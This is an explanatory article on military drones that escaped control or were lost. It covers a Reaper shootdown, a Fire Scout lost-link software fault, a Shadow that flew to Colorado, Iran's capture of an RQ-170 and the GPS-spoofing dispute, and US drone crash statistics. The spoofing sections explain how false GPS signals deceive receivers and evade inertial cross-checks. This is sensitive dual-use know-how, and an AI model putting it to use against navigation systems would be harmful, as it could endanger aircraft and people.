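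The shootdown could not wait until the Reaper reached the border, because a Reaper has long, thin wings and glides well. If it moved forward ten metres for every metre of height it lost, a Reaper hit 6,000 metres above the ground could travel another 60 kilometres without an engine. A Sidewinder that destroyed only the engine might have left it gliding into Tajikistan. The crew's last-minute control was therefore important, because they could steer the gliding aircraft into a mountainside inside Afghanistan.

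The Reaper was flying over empty mountains toward a foreign country, which made the decision to shoot it down about as easy as it could be. The choice is harder over populated land, as when a Navy Fire Scout flew toward Washington in 2010. Militaries have since shot down their own drones over Ukraine.

### The Indian drone that crossed into China

The Reaper never reached Tajikistan, so the diplomatic consequences of letting it enter the country are unknown. An Indian drone that crossed a contested border in 2017 gives some idea of them. According to The Diplomat's *China Protests as Indian Drone Crashes Across the Line of Actual Control* (2017), India said the drone was on a training mission inside Indian territory when a technical problem cut its contact with ground control. It then crossed the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border between India and China, near the Indian state of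 Sikkim, and crashed on the Chinese side.

The crash came at a bad time. *China says Indian drone 'invaded' its airspace, crashed* (Chiu, 2017) noted that India and China had ended a tense standoff between their troops at the border months earlier. Rediff's *China says Indian UAV 'crossed' LAC; India cites technical snag* (2017) put the crash near Doklam, the site of the standoff, but other reports placed it across from northern Sikkim. The date is also uncertain. When the two governments made the incident public on 7 December, unnamed sources told some reporters that the drone had gone missing earlier that week, while The Tribune reported that it had crashed ten days before.

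Indian forces at Nathu La, a mountain pass on the frontier, immediately used a military hotline to tell the Chinese army that the drone had developed a fault and crossed the border, according to Rediff's sources. China later replied with the drone's location. India's defence ministry told The Hindu that it was still investigating the cause and that the two countries were handling the matter through their established border procedures.

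China's public response was much sharper. It lodged a formal protest. The South China Morning Post's *Indian drone crashes after entering Chinese airspace* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, accused India of violating Chinese territory and told it to stop flying drones near the border. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was still due in Delhi for talks on 11 December.

A protest is a fairly mild penalty, especially so soon after a standoff. If Tajikistan had also responded with a protest, the violation of its airspace alone would hardly have justified destroying a $13 million aircraft. But India could telephone the other army to explain that its aircraft had been on a training flight, whereas the Reaper came from a combat mission and may have been carrying bombs. The risk from its weapons and the potential loss of its equipment were stronger reasons to shoot it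 down.

India could not prevent the loss of a drone that crashed in Chinese territory. Business Standard's *Indian drone crashes in China territory due to tech snag, Beijing protests* cites unnamed sources who identified it as a Heron, an Israeli-made reconnaissance aircraft, and quotes a Chinese official as saying that border troops had carried out "identification and verification" of it. India planned to ask for the drone back through diplomatic channels, according to Business Standard's *India says China was informed about drone that crashed*.

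## The Fire Scout that flew toward Washington in 2010

Less than a year after an F-15E shot down the Reaper, US commanders had to consider shooting down another of their own drones, this time near Washington. On 2 August 2010 a Navy test crew in southern Maryland lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, which flew toward the capital instead of returning to base. The crew regained control and landed it undamaged.

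### The flight

Northrop Grumman developed the Fire Scout from a small piloted helicopter, the Schweizer 333, to do reconnaissance for warships. It is nearly 24 feet long and has a gross weight of 3,150 pounds. On 2 August, one of the Navy's six test aircraft was due to fly a stored route over Webster Field, an annex of the Patuxent River naval air station, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

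The link failed about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter should then have gone straight back to the airfield and landed, as a Navy spokesman explained in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Cavas (2010), in *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma*, reported that the crew moved to a second ground control station, regained the link, and ordered the helicopter home.

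The accounts are consistent on most details but differ on the helicopter's height and distance. The Navy's programme manager, Captain Tim Dunigan, put it at 1,700 feet above the ground and about 40 miles south of Washington, in a statement reproduced in *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010). Phelps, in *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, gives 2,000 feet, which may be the same height measured from sea level and rounded up. FlightGlobal (2010) gives the distance as 20 nautical miles, or 23 ordinary miles, but converts it to 32 kilometres when it should be 37.

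Reports differ more on how long the crew had no control. A Navy spokesman said about 20 minutes, while Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010), relying on a Yahoo News blog, said more than half an hour. Each figure implies a different average speed:

| Time without control | Average speed over 23 miles | Time to cover the remaining 40 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 69 mph (60 knots) | 35 minutes |
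| 30 minutes | 46 mph (40 knots) | 52 minutes |

A helicopter of this type can easily fly at either speed, so the speeds do not show which figure is right. Both could be right if the longer one includes part of the flight home. The Navy's figure of 20 minutes is better sourced, but it cannot include the whole return trip, because the helicopter would have had to average 138 miles per hour to fly out and back in that time.

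### A command at the wrong moment

The link failed, and the lost-link routine did not bring the helicopter home. The Navy publicly explained only the routine's failure. The link returned when the crew changed stations, so the first station or its antenna had probably caused the break, and the helicopter's radio was probably working.

Dunigan blamed the failure to return on a "software anomaly", and Rear Admiral William Shannon called it a "software logic flaw". The Register reported that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as the lost-link routine was about to begin, causing the helicopter to abandon the routine.

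The basic routine had worked before. Space War's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003) describes a test at Webster Field in which the crew deliberately cut the link to an earlier model, the RQ-8A. The aircraft flew to a preset spot, landed and shut itself down. But this test would not have revealed a fault that depends on a command arriving after the link is first lost, because the link stayed down. A failing link may drop out and return several times, and a command can get through in between.

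The diagram below shows one way such a fault could work. It is a reconstruction from The Register's account, not the Navy's design. The software is always in one of a few states, and written rules determine when it moves to another.

```
RECONSTRUCTION

           silence passes                 routine
           the time limit                 begins
 NORMAL -------------------> LINK LOST -------------> RETURN HOME
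                                 |
                                 |  a command arrives
                                 |  before the routine begins
                                 v
                         NO RULE FOR THIS CASE
                         return cancelled,
                         helicopter flies on
```

Normally the software is in the "link lost" state only for a moment before it starts the return. If a command arrives during that moment, the software may treat it as proof that the crew is back in control and cancel the return. The link then drops again. If the software starts a return only when it leaves the "normal" state, which it has already left, the second loss doesn't start a return and the helicopter keeps flying on its last heading.

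Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. One remedy is to restart the timer after every command, so that a second loss of contact also sends the aircraft home. Another is to ignore new commands until the return has begun, but this briefly locks out a crew that has regained contact. The Navy said it had developed a software change but did not describe it.

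Testers can easily miss a race condition. Suppose each lost link has a 1% chance of triggering the fault (an invented figure). The chance of not seeing the fault is then about 61% after 50 lost links (0.99⁵⁰) and 37% after 100. According to the Navy, the Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006 without a similar incident.

The Register's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits that record, the successful test in 2003 and Shannon's phrase "logic flaw", but so would many other rare software faults.

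### Whether to shoot

Admiral James Winnefeld headed both US Northern Command and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. On 9 September he told reporters that the helicopter had been heading "right for the heart of the national capital region", according to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). He said the choice was to shoot it down, preferably not over a populated area, or to let it run out of fuel and hope it landed in a farmer's field. NORAD was about to launch F-16 fighters when it learned that the crew had regained control.

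The Hellcat had posed much the same dilemma near Los Angeles in 1956, although AFP called this one unprecedented. Both drones were flying slowly, which made them awkward targets for fast jets. An F-16 cannot fly as slowly as 69 miles per hour, so its pilot would have had to attack the helicopter in passes or circle it.

If the crew had waited for the fuel to run out, the Fire Scout would have reached Washington long before then on a steady course. The Navy wanted the aircraft to be able to spend three hours on station 110 nautical miles from its ship, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Even if it had taken off with only three hours of fuel, it would have had about 85 minutes of fuel left when the crew regained control, and Washington was 35 minutes away at the faster speed.

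Commanders at least knew what the aircraft was. The Navy told the FAA that the helicopter was its own, and the helicopter's transponder was sending the code for lost communications, as the FAA had not yet introduced a separate code for drones. According to CBS News, aircraft had entered the restricted airspace around Washington about twice a day since the September 2001 attacks. Controllers can normally radio the pilot of a stray aircraft with an instruction to turn round, but they could not do so in this case.

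The danger was smaller than some later descriptions suggest. Winnefeld said the military was "not close" to shooting the helicopter down, although a local newspaper report republished by UAS Vision said it almost did. Dunigan said no other aircraft had to change course. In Aviation Week's *Wayward Fire Scout Was Not A Threat, Officials Say*, Navy and industry sources pointed out that the helicopter had not come near Washington, but that was because the crew regained the link in time. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the helicopter would have turned back by itself.

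### Grounding and repair

The Navy grounded all six Fire Scouts but did not disclose the incident until 25 August, when journalists asked about it. Dunigan said new operating restrictions would prevent a repeat but did not describe them.

Flights were to resume on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, where the test range is large and few people live nearby. A repeat would be less dangerous there while the helicopters still lacked the new software, which the Navy expected to install in early October. Engineers had to validate the software before the helicopters could fly again from Webster Field. Fire Scouts were flying there again by 18 November, when the programme flew them at four sites in one day, according to the US Navy (2010).

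The programme's next annual report to Congress, the US Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010), stated that there were "no significant software issues at this time". Its executive summary did not mention the August flight, but it did say that another software version would be needed to correct deficiencies found in flight testing.

### Broken links and a self-destruct timer

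In June 2011, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, reported that the Fire Scout's main and backup data links dropped out unexpectedly even in ideal conditions. If the reported cause of the 2010 flight is correct, these dropouts are a safety concern because each one could lead to another timing fault.

Gilmore's team had watched ten rehearsal flights at Webster Field before a deployment to Afghanistan. According to passages of the report quoted by UAS Vision, all ten took off at least 14 minutes late, and 67 minutes late on average. One had to be cut short, and another could not finish its tasks because the link worked only within 10 nautical miles of the ground station. The other eight were apparently successful apart from the delays, although Fox News reported that the helicopter failed all ten.

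The Fire Scout did worse aboard the frigate USS Halyburton, where it completed 29 of 58 assigned missions. Nine others ended early because of failures in flight, and ten did not accomplish all their tasks. The remaining ten presumably never took off.

Northrop Grumman blamed a broken antenna for most of the problems on the Halyburton, and told Fox News that more than 97% of missions succeeded after the crew repaired it. A Navy spokeswoman said the helicopters had flown 650 hours in Afghanistan and completed 90% of their flights there. Defense One's *Fire Scouts in theater outshine test performances* (2011) reported that the helicopters had flown more than 1,000 hours on deployment by July.

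These figures may not contradict Gilmore's. A completion rate for flights may leave out missions cancelled before takeoff because of a fault, and his data came from early in the year. But DOT&E's annual report for 2011, which also covered later flights, still found that the system missed its targets for reliability and availability. The office said it had too little data to judge the helicopter's performance in Afghanistan.

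According to the best-known passage in Gilmore's report, as quoted by CDR Salamander (2011) in *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report*, the space bar on the ground control station's keyboard worked like the Enter key and activated whatever was selected in the current window. On the Halyburton, an operator's headset cord pressed the space bar and "activated the self destruct countdown timer".

How close the helicopter came to destruction is disputed. Fox News presented the incident as a near self-destruction caused by a single keystroke, but reported in the same article that the full procedure takes several steps and that the helicopter survived. The cord evidently started a countdown, but there is no good evidence that it could have completed the procedure alone. It was still a serious design fault, because termination systems are meant to require deliberate action and one of the steps could happen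 by accident.

Fox News also wrote that "the same glitch" had caused the flight toward Washington. This appears to be a mistake, because the Navy attributed that flight to the lost-link routine and never mentioned the keyboard in its statements.

A less famous fault in the same report is closer to what happened in 2010. If an operator deleted a target from the target list during a flight, the system lost its link, which could start the same sequence that had gone wrong over Maryland. The crew then had to follow an emergency procedure to regain control.

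### The losses of 2012

The Navy lost two Fire Scouts within eight days in 2012. On 30 March, one returned from a patrol off Africa to the frigate USS Simpson, but the automatic landing system could not lock on to it. After several attempts to land it, its operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and ditched it, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. They never lost control of the helicopter. Sailors recovered it from the sea that night.

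The second crashed in northern Afghanistan on 6 April during a routine surveillance mission. The Navy did not know why, and suspended flights by its 14 Fire Scouts while it reviewed their performance and procedures.

That year DOT&E again rated reliability unsatisfactory. Parts wore out much sooner than planned, and the Navy ran short of spares because it had bought them based on the planned figures. However, the testers rated safety and human factors (how well the system suits its operators) satisfactory.

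The Navy had planned to buy 168 production aircraft, but stopped making the MQ-8B after 23 and turned to a larger model, the MQ-8C. According to Defense Daily, DOT&E later judged the MQ-8C "not operationally effective" and "not operationally suitable".

### The Shadow that reached Colorado

The Fire Scout's crew knew roughly where it was throughout the incident, whereas in 2017 the US Army lost track of a drone completely and searched for it in the wrong state.

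Soldiers launched the RQ-7 Shadow, a small propeller-driven reconnaissance drone, from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona at 5:16 p.m. on 31 January. It lost contact with its ground station almost immediately, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). A search found nothing, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed nearby and broken up. Nine days later a hiker found the drone in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, missing a wing, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*.

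The drone had travelled 623 miles. Fortune (2017) described this as puzzling because a Shadow's normal range is 77 miles, but that figure probably describes how far away its crew can control it by radio. The drone's fuel lasts eight or nine hours, so it could cover 623 miles by averaging 69 to 78 miles per hour. It may have flown until its tank was empty and come down between one and two in the morning.

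The Army's mistake is a reason for caution in other cases where people assumed that a drone crashed as soon as contact was lost. One example is the Predator that vanished in July 2011, although the evidence for a crash was stronger in that case.

The Shadow should not have been able to leave the area. Under *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of emergency instructions for the type, an aircraft that loses its link stays inside its assigned airspace. The instructions also describe a termination system that stops the engine and opens a parachute. The system can activate automatically if the command link fails or the drone leaves its area and the crew cannot intervene.

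The parachute works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, presumably because it needs some height to open and would drift too far if it opened higher. Fortune noted that the Shadow must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear the mountains. Over the lower ground, that altitude would have been too high for the parachute to open. This may explain why the system did not stop the drone later in the flight, but not why it failed near the base, where the drone must have climbed through the 500 to 2,000 foot range.

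The flight's direction was partly luck. Fort Huachuca is about 15 miles from Mexico, and a Shadow flying south at the same speed would have crossed the border in less than 15 minutes. In April, more than two months after the flight, DSIAC reported that the Army was still investigating.

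## Iran's capture of a US RQ-170 in 2011 and the GPS spoofing dispute

The CIA lost a secret RQ-170 Sentinel drone in late 2011. Iranian troops found it, and Iran showed it on television. Iran said it had captured the aircraft electronically, and an Iranian engineer later said false GPS signals had made it land. US officials said it had malfunctioned. Neither government has published the evidence for its account.

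Lockheed Martin makes the RQ-170, an unarmed reconnaissance jet. It is a flying wing more than 40 feet across, whose shape and coatings make it hard for radar to detect. Fewer than ten were in operation when Iran captured one, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011).

### The loss and the display

The operators lost contact with the drone on 29 November, US time. The Air Force unit that flew the Sentinels alerted the Pentagon's command center, and other intelligence assets, possibly including a satellite, joined the search. Government Executive reports that officials considered sending a small special operations team to recover the drone, and that the military also planned to destroy it with a missile. They gave up both ideas once Iranian troops found it.

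The incident became public on 4 December, when Iranian media announced that the armed forces had brought down an American drone near the eastern border. An Iranian military official said it had suffered minor damage, though some early reports said it had been shot down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says its military has U.S. drone in its possession* (2011). The NATO-led force in Afghanistan replied the same day in ISAF Joint Command's *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2011), which said the drone might be an unarmed US aircraft that "had been flying a mission over western Afghanistan late last week" when its operators lost control.

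That account lasted less than two weeks. On 6 December, officials admitted that the aircraft had been working for the CIA but said it was unclear where it had been flying (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*). Two days later, US military officials were still telling ABC News that it had malfunctioned over western Afghanistan and glided into Iran. By 17 December, officials had confirmed that the mission was over Iran, according to a Reuters report published by Firstpost as *Pilot error may have caused Iran drone crash* (2011).

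It was doubtful from the start that the drone had glided to the place where Iran said it recovered it, at least 225 kilometres inside the country. Government Executive mentions altitudes of around 50,000 feet for the type, and the ground in that part of Iran is about 1,000 metres above sea level. Even if the glide had begun exactly at the border and followed a straight line, an unpowered aircraft would have had to travel about 16 metres forward for every metre of height it lost. A large flying wing might just manage that, but not if the glide had begun well inside Afghanistan.

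Iranian state television showed the drone on 8 December. It was tan, with scuff marks and a dent on one wing, and anti-American banners hid its underside. AsiaNews' *Tehran shows footage of top-secret US drone downed near Afghan border* reports that the defence analyst John Pike doubted it was genuine, because its shape differed from most photographs of the Sentinel and it looked too good to have crashed. A US defence official thought it was real. President Obama ended the doubt on 12 December when he said that the United States had asked for it back. The request went through the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, according to ABC News' *Obama* (2011), and a Revolutionary Guard commander had already said that Iran would refuse.

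Accounts differ on where and when the drone crashed. The engineer put the landing at Kashmar, 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. Iran's formal protest, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 8 December 2011* (2011), says the drone flew 250 kilometres into the country, to an area north of Tabas. The two towns are about 230 kilometres apart, though "north of Tabas" could describe a site between them. Some later accounts wrongly date the crash to 5 December, the day after Iran announced the capture.

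### The rival explanations

The best-known account appeared on 15 December in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The unnamed engineer, who was working on the captured aircraft, said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS data so that it landed itself in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan, and that they did not need to break into its control signals. According to him, the two sites were at almost the same altitude, but a difference of a few metres damaged the drone's belly, which was why banners covered it when Iran displayed the aircraft.

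Iranian officials had already made broader claims. In September 2011, a Revolutionary Guard general, Moharam Gholizadeh, told an Iranian news agency that Iran was working on a way to deceive GPS-guided missiles and divert them. When the drone appeared on television, another general attributed its capture to an "electronic ambush" that he said had also disabled its self-destruct system. Iran's protest to the United Nations, written the same day, mentions only "prompt and forceful action" by the armed forces, which could describe either firing a missile or transmitting a radio signal.

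The American explanation also changed, though it always excluded Iranian involvement. A Pentagon spokesman first ruled out "hostile activity of any kind". A senior official called the engineer's story "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack? 'Ridiculous,' Official Says* (2011). The officials who spoke to Reuters said investigators were looking at a combination of mechanical failure and pilot error.

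A former intelligence official told Fox News that a ten-week CIA review found that one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending bad information to its operator. A leading question was whether the bad data had led the operator to land the aircraft in Iran by mistake. Investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, had told Reuters in January 2012 that the service understood the cause, but according to the Iran Times he would not disclose it.

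Another possibility is that Iran jammed the drone's link without controlling its navigation. Stephen Trimble, an aviation journalist, told Fox News that the Iranian claims might be based on the Avtobaza, a truck-mounted Russian electronic warfare system that Iran had recently acquired. He thought it equally possible that the drone had malfunctioned and run out of fuel without Iranian interference.

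### How spoofing deceives a receiver

Spoofing works because a satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver multiplies a signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

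The clock in an ordinary receiver is too inaccurate for this, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite it solves

ρ = |x − s| + c·b

where ρ is the measured distance, s is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Position has three coordinates, which together with the clock error makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

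A spoofer transmits imitation GPS signals with the timing that a receiver would observe at a different location. If every signal arrived one microsecond late, the receiver's clock estimate would shift by a microsecond, but its calculated position would not change. To move the position, the spoofer has to make the delays differ between satellites in a consistent pattern. Many receivers check for a satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the others and ignore it. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2012 that this check is useless against a good spoofer, because all the false signals are consistent with each other.

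When a drone's GPS is spoofed, the autopilot still steers towards the same destination, but it works from a false position. If false signals make a drone appear to be 300 metres to the right of its route, the autopilot steers it 300 metres to the left. A spoofer who wants a drone to land in a particular place therefore has to know its destination.

GPS satellites transmit civil and military signals. The structure of the civil signals is published so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone with the right equipment imitate them. Humphreys compared them to Monopoly money, which is detailed but has no protection against forgery. The military signals are encrypted, so an attacker without the secret keys cannot forge them convincingly. The attacker can still jam them, or record and rebroadcast them with a delay, which allows much less freedom than forgery.

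### The Texas experiments

The Sentinel's capture led Humphreys's group to test whether spoofing could take over a drone. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), the group had mainly studied systems that use GPS to tell the time. The US Department of Homeland Security let the group run the test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, provided it brought its own equipment, including the drone.

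*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the experiment. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 uncrewed helicopter about five feet long, of a kind police forces use. Its navigation software combined a civil GPS receiver with inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. On 19 June 2012 its controller ordered it to hover 50 or 60 feet above the desert (the team's accounts differ), and the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

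The false signals captured the receiver and indicated that the helicopter was rising. The autopilot corrected for the false climb, and the helicopter dropped. A safety pilot took manual control about 10 feet above the ground. In these flights and a rehearsal at the university's football stadium, the team achieved what it called short-term control in three dimensions.

The Hornet Mini dived vertically even though it measured its height with an altimeter rather than GPS. Its software also used vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, and the false speed made those predictions wrong. A second sensor therefore helps only if the software checks whether the two disagree, instead of simply blending their readings. Humphreys made the same point to Congress about inertial sensors.

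The team cautioned that although making a drone crash was not difficult, steering one precisely was. The spoofer's operator in effect replaces part of the autopilot. The operator must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how the autopilot will react and estimate the drone's intended route.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) developed the theory further in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the position and velocity that the drone's navigation system computes. They distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, in which the spoofer tries to avoid alarms both in the receiver and in the software that compares GPS with other sensors. Their simulations suggested that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. Their field test demonstrated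 only "rudimentary control" of a helicopter drone, and the navigation errors became so large that the drone crashed. According to the 2012 accounts, the safety pilot prevented a crash, so Kerns and colleagues may be describing another flight, or what would have happened without him.

Taking full control of a drone through GPS spoofing was still a research problem in 2022. That year, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* tested popular commercial drones in a closed chamber, using false signals that an operator could change in real time with a keyboard or joystick. The paper treated steering a drone by GPS alone without crashing it as a challenge in itself, partly because modern drones also carry cameras and other navigation aids.

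These 2012 experiments showed that spoofing can move a real aircraft, but they are weak evidence about what happened to the Sentinel. The Hornet Mini used only civil signals, hovered in a known spot less than a kilometre from the transmitter, and carried cheap inertial sensors. Its owners wanted the attack to succeed and could see the aircraft throughout. The Texas team brought it down in a dive that a human pilot had to stop, whereas the Iranian engineer described an automatic landing. Shepard and colleagues themselves called the Iranian claims "highly questionable".

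### Testing the explanations against the aircraft

A missile hit or a steep dive from high altitude would have left wreckage, not the airframe Iran displayed, so Iran's first reports of a shootdown were almost certainly wrong. But the Sentinel could have come down gently without a controlled landing. A person familiar with the design told Reuters that once the aircraft was low enough, its aerodynamics made a catastrophic crash impossible. One official said it had broken into several large pieces, which Iran then reassembled. That description would fit a forced landing after a fault, a mistaken landing by an operator, or a landing caused by spoofing.

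The drone's underside, which the banners hid, would be more informative. If the drone was landing on what its computer calculated to be its home runway, it should have lowered its wheels, and a drop of a few metres would then have damaged the landing gear before the belly. A drone that glided to the ground might have had its wheels up.

David Cenciotti raised a different problem in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011): to land on autopilot, a drone needs to be aligned with the runway and have an obstacle-free approach, as well as be at the right altitude. He also expected a Sentinel that lost its link to circle until the link came back or the fuel ran out, rather than try to land.

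Other experts described the lost-link routine differently. The robotics specialist Peter Singer said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source* (2011) that the Sentinel was programmed to circle or land. The analyst Loren Thompson said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* that it should return to base, and that its failure to do so pointed to a software or mechanical fault. The engineer's account is possible only if the routine included an automatic landing. If Cenciotti was right, false GPS signals alone could not have caused such a landing.

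The most common objection to the engineer's claim is that a military aircraft on a secret mission would normally use encrypted GPS signals, which Shepard and colleagues describe as incredibly difficult to spoof. The engineer told the Monitor that "cracking" the drone's protected GPS coordinates was no harder than an earlier Iranian attack on Google's security certificates. The comparison is weak, because stealing or forging certificates on a computer network does not provide the keys to a military radio signal.

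Some experts have suggested that Iran could have got around the encryption by jamming the military GPS signals and spoofing the civil ones, if the drone was designed to fall back on civil GPS. That would have been a poor design for a spy plane, because losing the military signals over hostile territory is itself a sign of attack. The Sentinel's navigation system is secret, so nobody outside the programme can say whether it had this fallback.

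The inertial sensors create a larger but less discussed difficulty. The drone flew from Kandahar, roughly 800 kilometres from Kashmar. To make its computer accept an airfield near Kashmar as Kandahar, the Iranians would have had to introduce an error of that size. If they had done this suddenly, the inertial system would have shown that the aircraft could not have moved so far, and a competent design would have rejected the GPS position.

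A gradual deception is harder to notice but takes a long time. Humphreys estimated that a spoofer could introduce a false acceleration of up to about 0.1 metres per second squared in an aircraft with good inertial sensors without a cross-check catching it. At that rate, a false speed of 100 metres per second would take nearly 17 minutes to build up, by which time the position error would be 50 kilometres. At that speed, the error would take about two more hours to reach 800 kilometres. This calculation is rough, and a badly designed navigation system might accept much faster changes. Otherwise, Iran would have had to keep false signals locked onto a moving aircraft for over two hours, across hundreds of kilometres, without triggering a warning.

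Iran would also have had to know where the aircraft was. Humphreys told Congress that a spoofer needs the target's position to within a few metres to take over smoothly and control it precisely, which implies tracking it by radar or laser. Lockheed Martin designed the Sentinel to evade radar, and its flight planners chose routes that turned its more visible surfaces away from known Iranian sites. Government Executive noted that Iranian radar could have detected the drone more easily at lower altitudes. That would explain how Iran found it after something else had brought it down, but not how Iran tracked it beforehand.

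A spoofer who only wants to confuse a drone does not need such precise tracking. Iran might have disrupted the Sentinel's navigation and been lucky in where it landed. But the engineer claimed the Iranians had chosen the landing site.

Jamming the drone's link would have been much easier for Iran than spoofing its GPS, because jamming requires neither secret keys nor the drone's exact position. If the drone then circled until its fuel ran out, as Cenciotti expected, it could have glided down inside Iran in roughly the condition seen on television. But mission planners are unlikely to have programmed a spy plane to circle over Iran, so its lost-link routine would also have had to fail. A drone's satellite antenna also points upward, which gives it some protection from jammers on the ground.

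The American account is easier to accept on technical grounds, since complex aircraft malfunction and several Predators had already disappeared after faults that investigators could not fully explain. But all its details come from anonymous officials, whose government had at first misled the public about where the drone was flying. In December 2011 Government Executive noted that officials saw no evidence of hacking, but that "it's not clear how they would know that". Once the link was down, they had no data from the aircraft.

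The CIA review suggests that something went wrong before contact was lost, since a faulty data stream could mislead the operator only while the return link still worked. That contradicts the engineer's account, in which jamming came first, but does not quite exclude spoofing. A congressional official familiar with the review told Fox News that the drone's information "was not lining up" and blamed a US technical problem, but false GPS signals would also make a drone's satellite and inertial positions disagree. Without the aircraft, investigators who could not reproduce the fault had limited means of distinguishing a broken sensor from one receiving false signals, unless the data recorded before the loss contained other clues.

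On the public evidence, a malfunction is the most likely cause, perhaps combined with an operator's mistake. Jamming may have contributed. The engineer's full account, in which Iran landed the aircraft precisely where it chose, requires a weak navigation design, excellent tracking of a stealth aircraft and a lost-link routine that happened to help Iran. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which included an interview with Humphreys, judged the claim slightly more favorably, calling it not implausible but far harder to carry out than Iran's boast suggested.

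### What has emerged since, and what would settle it

Nothing published since 2012 has resolved the dispute. Iran made a similar claim in February 2019, when a Revolutionary Guard general said that his forces had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* compared the accompanying video with satellite images and found that it was probably genuine footage of an American drone, most likely an Army Gray Eagle, that had made a forced landing near Haditha in Iraq in about July 2016. The video did not show Iran controlling the aircraft, and Bellingcat noted that anyone who had taken control could have tried to fly it to Iranian-held territory. Iran had apparently obtained real video and claimed more than it proved. The same could be true of the Sentinel, but the 2019 claim is not evidence of how Iran captured that aircraft.

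The United States kept using the RQ-170. Schwartz said in January 2012 that the remaining Sentinels were still flying, and according to The Aviationist (2026), leaked Pentagon documents showed nine reconnaissance missions over the Black Sea from September 2022. This suggests that the Air Force did not think an enemy could easily take one over, or had fixed the vulnerability.

Iran copied the aircraft, displaying a full-size version beside the original in May 2014 and smaller ones later, including an attack drone in 2016. In April 2026 the US military released a video of an air strike that apparently destroyed one of the copies, though The Aviationist said the targets might have been decoys. The copies show that Iran studied the Sentinel's shape closely, but they are not evidence of how it came down. In its report on the strike, The Aviationist still listed both spoofing and a simple fault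 as possible causes of the loss.

The strongest evidence would be the aircraft's navigation record, if it kept one and the data survived. Spoofing should appear there as a growing gap between the GPS position and the inertial estimate, along with a change in the strength of the satellite signals. In February 2013 Iran released footage that it said came from the drone's camera, so it could apparently read some of the onboard data. If Iran also has a navigation record that supports the engineer's story, it has had good reason to publish it, although this might help the United States prevent another capture.

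American records of the data the drone sent before operators lost contact would show whether its navigation or its link failed first, and whether its receiver was using military or civil signals. American records of its lost-link routine would show whether it could have tried to land. Photographs of its underside from December 2011 would be less conclusive, but they could show whether the wheels were down.

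There might also be evidence from sources outside both governments' control. A transmitter that imitated civil GPS strongly enough to capture a high-flying drone from a long distance could also have affected airliners and other receivers nearby. Reports of navigation errors over north-eastern Iran at the end of November 2011 would support the theory that Iran spoofed the civil signals. A lack of such reports would be only weak evidence against it, because a narrow beam aimed at the drone could have missed other receivers.

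## How often US Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks crash

Runaway drones account for a small share of US military drone accidents. Most crashes have more ordinary causes, such as engine failure or a pilot's mistake on landing. The Washington Post's *War zones*, an investigation published in June 2014, counted accidents in the first twelve years after the September 2001 attacks. Later figures come mainly from the Air Force Safety Center.

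### The Washington Post's count

The Washington Post obtained more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records under the Freedom of Information Act and found 418 major crashes of large military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. The Air Force's fighters and attack planes had about as many major crashes in that period but flew far more hours.

Of the 418 crashes, 194 were Class A mishaps, the most severe US military accident category. An accident is Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs more than a threshold, then $2 million. The other 224 were Class B, costing between $500,000 and $2 million. The military withheld even the dates and places of the Class B crashes, so the Post could examine causes only for Class A. The count excludes drones the CIA operated covertly, such as the Sentinel that Iran captured.

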